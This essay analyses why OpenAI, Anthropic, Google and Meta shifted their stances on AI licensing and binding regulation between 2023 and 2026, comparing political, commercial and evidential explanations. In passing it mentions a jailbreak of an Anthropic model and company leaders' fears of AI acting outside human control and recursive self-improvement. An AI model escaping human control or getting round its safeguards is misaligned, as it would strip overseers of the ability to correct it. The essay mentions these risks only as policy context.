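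Altman's language was also changing before the election. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, "Who will control the future of AI?", he argued that the only choice was between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an authoritarian one. He asked for stronger security, more data centres and power plants, and a clear policy on exports. He had therefore set out the main themes of his 2025 testimony more than three months before Trump's victory and six months before DeepSeek released R1.

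But Altman still discussed international safety institutions in the article. He wrote that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency was one possible model, and suggested linking the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up. He did not mention licences. His prepared statement for the 2025 hearing again contrasted democratic and authoritarian AI, but left out the institutions.

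### A state bill and a federal licence

OpenAI may still have wanted licences when it opposed SB 1047, since a company can consistently want one strict federal regulator and oppose 50 state ones. Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency but had never asked California for anything similar. Kwon's letter explicitly argued for federal rather than state regulation.

OpenAI was already supporting light federal measures in 2024, which is evidence against the view that politics later changed what it asked for. At the end of July it endorsed three Senate bills. The most relevant, Senator Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act, would have established the AI Safety Institute in law and had it develop voluntary standards. The other two would have given researchers access to computing power and funded AI education. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily agreed to let the institute test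 their models.

None of this amounted to a licence, though a licensing proposal did exist. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who had led the 2023 hearing, published a framework that September under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. The framework was only an outline, and a company has more reason to endorse a bill that might pass. Still, if OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because it wanted strict federal rules, this was the obvious plan to promote, and OpenAI did not include it among the measures it endorsed in July 2024.

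Altman was still asking for more regulation than his company was. In May 2024 he said on the *All-In* podcast that he would like an international agency to make sure the most powerful systems had reasonable safety testing. He preferred an agency to detailed laws, which he thought would be out of date within a year, though he was also nervous about overreach. In September he made his comparison with aircraft and medicines to Oprah Winfrey. He stopped making such requests only after the election, and the earliest clear sign that he had stopped is from April 2025.

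The election explains the later part of OpenAI's shift better than the earlier part. By the summer of 2024, under a Democratic president, OpenAI was already formally asking for voluntary measures. After November it went further and asked Washington for protection from state safety laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and its chief executive publicly abandoned the idea of a licensing agency. The election also fits the timing better than DeepSeek's release of R1 does, because OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint after the vote but before R1 came out.

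However, all four companies faced the same administration in 2025, and only Anthropic campaigned for a new binding rule, even though Trump's AI adviser publicly attacked the company. Politics limited what any of them could hope to win in Washington, but Anthropic's example suggests that the others could have done more to seek binding rules.

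## The view that commercial interest explains both positions

A fourth explanation is that commercial interest motivated both positions. On this view, Altman asked for licences in 2023 because they suited OpenAI, and called prior approval disastrous in 2025 because it no longer suited the company. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman at the first hearing, wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that he had believed Altman at the time but probably should not have.

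On this view, a licensing requirement in 2023 would have been a small burden on OpenAI and might have kept rivals out. By 2025, it would have slowed a much larger business without restricting competitors abroad.

### How a licence can protect the companies that hold it

The standard account of why companies want regulation dates to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and gains most from it. The article became the main reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never used the phrase.

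Stigler argued that an industry would want rules rather than cash because new firms would rush in to share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let a single new major airline start since 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew immensely and more than 5,000 truckers a year applied for licenses. Rules can also hold back rivals from another industry. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

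Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the same reasoning to technology. A few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while the harm to the public is spread too thinly for anyone to fight the rule. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

Even a rule that treats every firm alike can favour large ones. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork, whatever the size of the company. That is 1% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. The smaller firm may also have no other product to bring in money while it waits for permission.

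This part of the theory fits frontier models rather badly. Anyone who can spend a billion dollars on training a model can find another $20 million. Altman also wanted lighter rules for start-ups, which would make the licence a poor barrier against them. Wanting lighter rules doesn't prove good faith, since Stigler found that political bargaining tends to favour small firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%.

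Rivals that published their model weights had more to fear from licensing. In a memo leaked in early May 2023, a Google researcher warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source AI. A licensing agency might well have refused to license open releases above the threshold, because it could not recall them. OpenAI would not have faced this obstacle, since it kept the weights of its best models private. That gave OpenAI a motive to support licensing, though there is no direct evidence that Altman acted on it.

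If OpenAI asked for regulation in 2023 to shut out competitors, that was unusual for a technology company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the industry has very rarely lobbied for rules for that purpose in recent decades. A critique of Stigler in ProMarket (2021) argues more generally that industries often resist new regulation, perhaps most of the time, and shape it only once they cannot prevent it. Companies resisted the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s, then played a prominent part in the new agencies' work. If that is the usual pattern, OpenAI's opposition in 2025 was to be expected, and its request in 2023 was the exception. Perhaps Altman thought in 2023 that regulation was coming anyway and wanted to help design it.

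### What a three-month delay would cost

OpenAI had much more revenue to lose by 2025. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, puts its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, dates the $2 billion rate to the end of 2023. OpenAI's actual revenue in 2025 was lower, at $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

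Now suppose that a new model would raise revenue by a fifth, and that a government review holds it back for three months. The fifth is an invented figure. The lost sales are

annual revenue × 20% × 3/12.

That comes to $100 million at the 2023 rate and $1 billion at the 2025 rate. A harsher assumption is that the delay sets back all of the company's growth by three months. OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling every year, so its annualized revenue would then be about 24% lower than without the delay, a gap of about $0.5 billion in 2023 and nearly $5 billion in 2025.

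The tenfold increase does not by itself explain the change of sides. Under the milder assumption, the delay costs 5% of annual revenue in both years. The value of keeping rivals out also grows with revenue, because there are more sales to protect, and the fixed cost of paperwork becomes easier to bear. If only OpenAI's size had changed, a licence worth having in 2023 would be worth more in 2025.

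The next table adds another invented figure for protection, the share of its sales that OpenAI would lose to rivals without the licence.

| Invented case | Annual revenue | Share protected | Share lost to delay | Net effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 8% | 5% | Gains $60 million |
| 2025, only revenue grows | $20 billion | 8% | 5% | Gains $600 million |
| 2025, foreign rivals escape the licence | $20 billion | 2% | 5% | Loses $600 million |
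| 2025, delay costs a larger share | $20 billion | 8% | 10% | Loses $400 million |

So the commercial explanation needs something besides growth, and there are two good candidates. The first is foreign competition. Stigler noted that an industry has less use for regulation when it cannot control the substitutes for its product, as when bus passengers can share a car instead. By 2025 the substitutes for OpenAI's models included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's open models, both from Chinese companies.

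Faster competition could also have made delay more expensive. GPT-4 stayed ahead of its rivals for about a year after its release in March 2023. By 2025 a leading model might be overtaken within months, so a three-month wait could use up much of its highest-earning period. But if a rule delayed every American developer equally, OpenAI would lose customers only to foreign developers, so this explanation also depends partly on competition from abroad.

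The dates do not fit well with foreign competition as the main cause. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, the strongest open rival was Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model that an American licensing requirement would have covered. Foreign competition fits the timing of Altman's own change, in the spring of 2025, much better.

A simpler possibility is that the cost of any delay, which was remote when Altman proposed licences for future models, was close by 2025.

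### The money at stake by 2025

OpenAI's investors had also come to expect much more. Microsoft committed a reported $10 billion in January 2023. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and in March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. About a year later it raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private fundraising on record, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

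OpenAI needed money to cover its spending, which according to Stan was $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development. Three months of spending at that rate comes to $8.5 billion, far more than the $1 billion of lost sales in the example above. OpenAI would owe most of that whether or not it had a new model on sale. It therefore had to keep persuading investors that it would continue to grow, and a regulator that could stop its next product would make that harder. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was projecting revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030.

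The Stargate plan added another kind of commitment. In January 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX announced that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Much of the money still had to be found. Friar writes that a company has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, and that OpenAI's revenue has risen in step with its capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A company that orders data centres that far ahead needs new models to sell when the centres open.

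Data centres also need land, power lines, chips and permits, all of which governments can speed up or hold back. Stargate therefore explains Altman's long list of infrastructure requests in 2025 more directly than it explains his answer about prior approval, though it gave him another reason not to annoy the White House.

OpenAI was changing its legal form at the same time. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 added a company that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors. SoftBank could cut the 2025 funding round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. On 5 May 2025, three days before Altman testified, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control of the new company. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a public benefit corporation,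 a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27%, and investors' returns were no longer capped.

The journalist Karen Hao, whom Marcus quotes, describes OpenAI as a non-profit "in name only" that was "aggressively commercializing products such as ChatGPT". "In name only" is too strong legally, since the foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board. But removing the caps on returns let investors gain without limit from faster growth.

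All this grew steadily from 2023 to 2025, while OpenAI's position on regulation shifted in stages. That timing fits better than Trump's election or the release of R1, both of which came after the shift had begun. But almost everything about OpenAI grew during those years, including its lobbying staff and its experience of European law, so the timing alone is modest evidence for the commercial explanation.

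### How companies influence the rules

Much of the research on AI companies' influence uses a broader idea of capture than Stigler's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that industry influence produces against the public interest. By that definition, weak rules can count as capture, just as strict ones can.

They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, and the other ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Nobody they approached was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. These are the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most:

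| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering officials towards particular problems or solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| The social or technical status of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet made their products profitable, so they had no market position to defend. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

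This is evidence against the first half of the commercial explanation, and it comes from people with no obvious reason to defend the companies. But the sample is small, and the counts measure what experts noticed, which may differ from what worked. The remark about unprofitable products is also evidence against the theory, because if companies seek barriers once they have a market to defend, OpenAI should have wanted licences more in 2025 than in 2023.

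One interviewee described a motive that fits 2025 better. Large companies may want a law that copies what they already do, so that they face no new costs while competitors have to catch up. Another interviewee said companies were already telling policymakers to avoid regulation so that America could win an AI arms race with China. This was a year before DeepSeek's R1 and before Trump's return to office, so neither event can have prompted that argument.

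Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that a company's safety work can itself steer governments towards voluntary rules. They find that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes a voluntary safety policy look sufficient. The same companies describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. The proposed remedy is more research, often funded by companies, which in turn makes the voluntary system look more credible still.

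OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of measuring AI risks was "nascent", and in 2024 Amodei made the same point about SB 1047 to argue against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge find that companies use open release in a similar way. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law exempts much of it. Meta calls its Llama models open source, a label others dispute, and Yew and Judge suspect that this could help the company claim such exemptions.

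The loop explains how a leader can praise outside testers and oppose a binding test in the same hearing, as Altman did. Yew and Judge say that the safety work may also be useful. But the science of testing really was young, and their argument leaves companies no way to avoid blame, since a developer that tests its models is seen as heading off regulation and one that doesn't is seen as reckless.

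A newer study of public comments found less support for this view than might be expected. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, and the researchers found little sign that companies used comments alone to control what regulators knew. However, the study counted citations and did not measure influence, and a chief executive who can call a senator has little need to cite evidence in a public comment.

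### Whether the founders' fears were genuine

Some critics go further and say that the leaders never believed in the dangers they described. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, disagrees. He reasons that if talk of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies should have joined in. Most of them instead played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

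Lovely also points out that the fears are older than the companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post soon afterwards, he said that governments should regulate its development. He had no AI company to protect at the time. Amodei co-wrote the research paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he was working at Google and five years before Anthropic was founded.

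Altman's 2015 posts are the best evidence that his request to the Senate was more than a tactic. They may have been somewhat self-interested, because he was soon trying to recruit Elon Musk, who was worried about AI, to help fund a new laboratory. Lovely thinks OpenAI probably gained more than anyone from talk of catastrophe. He also reports that an employee at a leading company, who had discussed the matter privately with nearly everyone relevant, usually found the concern genuine. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but the employee had a chance to know.

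Altman's tone changed as the business grew. By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Lovely attributes such changes mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but says the leaders' views may have changed as they saw how AI was developing.

Personal wealth is harder to assess. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus objects that Altman had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run. A small indirect holding seems unlikely to have decided his position on licences, though as chief executive he also had his company's survival and his own standing to consider.

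Both sides overestimate how much an executive's sincerity settles. An executive can sincerely fear a technology and still favour the remedy that costs his company least. He can also come to believe that a rule is unwise at about the time it becomes inconvenient. If that happened to Altman, his statement that he had learned more about how government works would be true, but commercial interest would still have influenced what he learned.

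### Comparing the four companies

Commercial interest does not easily explain Anthropic's position. Anthropic needed outside capital as badly as OpenAI did, and raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion and $13 billion in September at $183 billion. By Amodei's account, its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in the first nine months or so of the year, so its cost of delay was growing even faster than OpenAI's. It still campaigned for a binding law, while *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, an online comparison, found that every other American frontier company supported federal preemption of state laws, even without an adequate federal framework to replace them.

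But SB 53, the law Anthropic supported, would not delay any release. Since 2023 Anthropic had dropped the demand that could have cost it months of sales, which was that models pass tests before release. Amodei accepted a possible "substantial slowdown" in 2023, when his company had very little revenue to lose. Anthropic's position changed less than OpenAI's, but it changed in the direction one would expect as its business grew.

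The table sets out the differences that people most often use to explain the companies' positions in 2025.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Published model weights | Leader's view of extinction risk | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, with growing sales to businesses | Two smaller models, from August 2025 | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed prior approval; offered voluntary tests |
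| Anthropic | Sales to businesses and software developers | None | Amodei signed | Campaigned for a transparency law |
| Google DeepMind and Google | Advertising | Smaller models only | Hassabis signed | Resisted broad disclosure duties |
| Meta | Advertising | Its main models | Zuckerberg did not sign | Resisted most; refused the EU code |

Google and Meta could pay for AI out of advertising profits, so neither had to persuade new investors every year. They had also never called for AI licensing, and their positions changed less than OpenAI's. Meta's resistance to regulation is consistent with its practice of releasing models openly.

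Anthropic's customers may partly explain why it stood apart. A bank or hospital that builds on a model wants to know that the model is reliable, so a reputation for safety helps to sell it. A law that makes rivals publish their safety plans lets customers compare companies. If this explanation is right, OpenAI should have become more supportive of such laws as its own business sales grew. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

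Four cases are too few to show which differences between the companies mattered. Anthropic was the only one of the four that sold mainly to businesses, the only one that published no weights, and the only one whose founders had left a rival partly over safety. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could explain its position. The companies also watched and responded to one another, so the cases are not independent.

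Four cases can disprove sweeping claims. Anthropic's case shows that needing capital does not always make a company oppose binding rules. A leader's fear of extinction does not guarantee that his company will keep asking for strict rules, because Altman signed the statement too and OpenAI did not keep asking for them. If keeping weights private led companies to want regulation, Google and OpenAI would have behaved more like Anthropic.

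### The capture charge against Anthropic

The accusation of regulatory capture that drew the most attention in 2025 was aimed at Anthropic. On 13 October Jack Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", based on a talk at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought that advanced AI really was a strange creature that its makers did not fully understand. He urged the public to make companies disclose what they knew, for example about jobs, children's safety and models that behave in unintended ways.

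David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

Amodei responded in his 21 October statement defending Anthropic's support for SB 53. He listed areas where the company agreed with the administration, including the administration's AI Action Plan and work for the Defense Department. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the business. He also noted that Anthropic had given up significant revenue when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies.

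The text of SB 53 supports Amodei against the charge of regulatory capture. Its revenue threshold puts the heavier duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors and exempts nearly every start-up from them. Capture of the kind Stigler described requires a rule that keeps newcomers out, and these duties don't apply to newcomers until they are large.

Sacks's argument is stronger if capture means turning a company's existing practices into law, as Wei and colleagues' interviewee described. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little new work from it, while a large competitor without a policy would have to write one. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published safety frameworks, so the advantage was small. Tran and colleagues cite a relevant warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule is not a product of capture just because it matches one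 group's preferences.

Sacks's complaint about other states' laws is stronger. Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act as well as SB 53, and a start-up that grows quickly may have to comply with several such laws. That would be a fair argument for a single federal standard, which Amodei said he preferred.

The accusation probably did Anthropic some harm. Its competitors had good relations with the White House, and a company planning only for the next year's contracts would have kept quiet about state laws. Someone who favors the commercial explanation can reply that the quarrel with Sacks was good publicity among customers and recruits who care about safety.

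### What would count against the theory

That reply illustrates the theory's main weakness, which is that someone clever enough can find a commercial motive for any position. If OpenAI asks for licences, the theory can attribute this to a wish to shut out rivals, and if it opposes them, to a wish to avoid delay. If Anthropic supports a law, the motive can be protecting its brand or burdening its competitors. Because the theory fits every possible outcome, it can't explain why a company took one position rather than another.

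The theory can be tested if its supporters say in advance which interest matters and how much. The clearest evidence against it would be a company asking for a rule that would delay its own best product, at a time when the rule might pass and rivals would escape some of the burden. Amodei's testimony in July 2023 met some of these conditions, but his company had few sales to delay. The same request from a company with billions in revenue would be much harder to explain by profit.

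The theory would also be less plausible if companies with similar customers, costs and rivals kept taking different positions, or if a company kept the same position while its commercial stakes changed greatly. Google comes closest to the second case, having opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in 2022 and again in 2025, after a turbulent period for the industry. However, because of its advertising business, Google had less at stake in AI than OpenAI did.

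Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. OpenAI's emails and memos might show whether its leaders discussed competitors, investors, Congress or safety when they decided to call for licensing and, later, to stop.

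## What each explanation predicts, and the test of 2026

Even without internal documents, the explanations can be compared by what each predicts would happen next. In 2026, the factors that might influence company leaders all changed. Models showed dangerous abilities in public, the White House began to restrict releases, and Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares.

| Explanation | If danger becomes visible | If officials become readier to regulate | If delay becomes more costly for a company |
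|---|---|---|---|
| Little really changed | Leaders who wanted licences for dangerous future models ask for them again | No change | No change |
| New evidence | Leaders ask for stricter rules, whether or not officials want them | No change from this alone | No change |
| Politics | No change until officials react | Leaders ask for roughly what officials will accept | No change |
| Commercial interest | Change only if the danger affects sales | Leaders try to shape the coming rules so that their own company pays little | Leaders resist any rule that could hold up a release |

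The first row gives the defender's version. Critics who think little changed would expect the companies to keep resisting binding rules for products they were about to sell. All these predictions are easier to make after the event, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

### The order of events

- **Spring 2026:** Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that it can find serious flaws in widely used software.
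- **About 1 June:** Anthropic files for a public share offering.
- **2 June:** President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models, and OpenAI publishes a plan for federal law.
- **3 June:** Altman meets members of Congress.
- **10 June:** Amodei publishes "Policy on the AI Exponential".
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models.
- **1 July:** Altman proposes an international forum in the *Financial Times*.
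- **14 July:** Hassabis proposes a standards body.
- **28 July:** Zuckerberg publishes a memo on open access to AI.

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Amodei. An attacker can use such a flaw to break into a computer, and a defender can repair it. A browser's maker can check for itself whether a flaw is real. Officials had found it easier to discount the biological risks that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025, which were based on the companies' own tests of what a novice might do.

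The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was a cautious response. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the scheme covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

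The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft gave the government 90 days for its review, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). So part of the industry wanted a shorter review even though companies could refuse it.

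### OpenAI: compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI asked for more than the order offered. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, and that the law make this compulsory once CAISI had the staff and expertise. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. But CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

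This was a clear change from 2025, when OpenAI had offered only voluntary tests and asked for protection from liability. It now wanted companies to stay accountable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. It also wanted Congress to build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois and then preempt state rules on the same risks.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line. She compared the proposed evaluator to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Publicity and lawsuits may discipline a company in ordinary cases, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She also worried that, under the deadline, a shortage of government testers would result in automatic permission, and she suggested a limited extension instead.

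That shortage was a realistic prospect. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Khan also saw a danger in the timing, because Congress could preempt state laws in a day but CAISI might need years to develop the tests that were supposed to replace them.

Altman made the same case in person. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he wanted more money and scientists for the Commerce Department's testing, and urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with his message, but OpenAI took the same position in its written plan.

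### Anthropic: a power to block, two days before the government used one

Amodei went further on 10 June. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release that failed to meet high safety standards, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

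The legislative proposal that came with the essay is less strict. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their own models and publish a report on the risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, examine the best models and publish a review. The proposal does not require the evaluator to finish before each new model comes out.

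A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid further releases, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offered these powers as options, suggested that the agency might have to go to court to use them, and accepted that lawmakers could begin with something lighter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei as wanting an agency that could block a release "from Day 1", which fits his essay better than his company's proposal.

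On 12 June the Commerce Department did something similar with its existing export-control powers. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was narrow and said that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports.

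Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating before it could restore Fable 5. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. OpenAI released the model publicly in early July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

Amodei's company asked on Wednesday for the government to have the power to block models, then disputed the use of that power on Friday. The timing looks awkward, but Amodei had asked for decisions based on outside tests, with protection against arbitrary or political ones, and the directive came with no published standard. Still, the episode suggests that a company's support for blocking in principle is a poor guide to how it will react when the government blocks its own model.

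### The July proposals

In his *Financial Times* article, Altman called for an international forum, led by the United States, that would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that enforcement would be hard, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Altman had raised the idea before Mythos. In February he said that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), and he had suggested the same in 2023 and 2024.

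Hassabis's plan was more detailed. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and independent experts would sit on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

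In his memo of 28 July, Zuckerberg instead presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in which a few companies and governments control AI, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He had made a similar argument in a memo the previous summer, but had also warned then that some models might be too risky to publish.

The next table compares the proposals that included some form of review with the licence Altman requested in 2023.

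| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Compulsory? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licence, 2023 | Developers and independent auditors | A licensing agency | Yes | Those above a capability threshold |
| Executive order, 2 June | The government | Nobody, under the order | No | Those with cyber abilities above a level the NSA sets |
| OpenAI, 2 June | CAISI | Nobody; the developer decides | Yes, once CAISI is ready | The most capable, with no threshold defined |
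| Anthropic, 10 June | The developer, plus an independent evaluator or the government | A government agency, perhaps through a court | Yes | Those trained with over 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Altman's forum, 1 July | An international forum would analyse risks | Unclear; access to AI would depend on following the rules | For those who want access | Advanced AI in general |
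| Hassabis, 14 July | A standards body funded mainly by industry, with federal agencies | The standards body, in the second stage | Voluntary first, required later | Those above set benchmark scores, from any country, open or closed |

OpenAI's plan keeps the tests and audits from Altman's 2023 proposal but removes the agency's power to refuse permission. Anthropic's plan would let a government agency stop releases, as a licensing agency could, but developers would not need a permit in advance. The second stage of Hassabis's plan amounts to pre-release approval by an industry-funded body. That body would approve models but, unlike the agency proposed in 2023, could not withdraw a company's licence. Altman's forum would rely on access to technology as a reward. In 2023, he had wanted an international body as well as national licences. The executive order explicitly avoids licensing.

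Axios wrote that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions". They agreed on outside testing before a model's public release. But OpenAI still disagreed with Amodei and Hassabis on whether anyone should be able to stop a release, which was central to the 2023 request.

### The reasons they gave for acting then

Amodei said transparency had been right for 2025, but "now the risks are clearly here". He expected biological risks to follow the cyber risks, and thought AI acting outside human control might come soon after. He also gave a political reason, saying that evidence of danger, early signs of economic disruption and a public backlash had made policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions".

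Hassabis told Axios that the cyber risks were "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have the same abilities, as well as much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones. He also called the crackdown on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call", because it showed that Washington needed something more durable than improvised orders. He wanted the body he had proposed to be operating by the end of the year.

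OpenAI's plan mentions AI's growing abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. In his July article, quoted by Reece (2026), Altman argued that AI companies develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". In September, looking back on his first testimony, he told Axios, "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He thought Congress hadn't acted because people found it hard to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

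That account leaves out OpenAI's part in the delay. Congress did fail to pass a law, but OpenAI had also stopped asking for the kind Altman proposed in 2023, and in June 2026 he was lobbying against that proposal's central feature.

### Whether the proposals would protect the companies that made them

The charge of regulatory capture returned almost immediately. On the day of Amodei's essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

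The thresholds partly resolve this. Anthropic's threshold would exempt a newcomer until it was very large. Hassabis's would exempt start-ups and universities whose models were not at the frontier, but would immediately cover a small company that built an excellent model. OpenAI set no threshold. Khan thinks OpenAI's tests and audits could work like a tollbooth for a start-up about to reach the frontier, and that much depends on where Congress puts the line and who pays.

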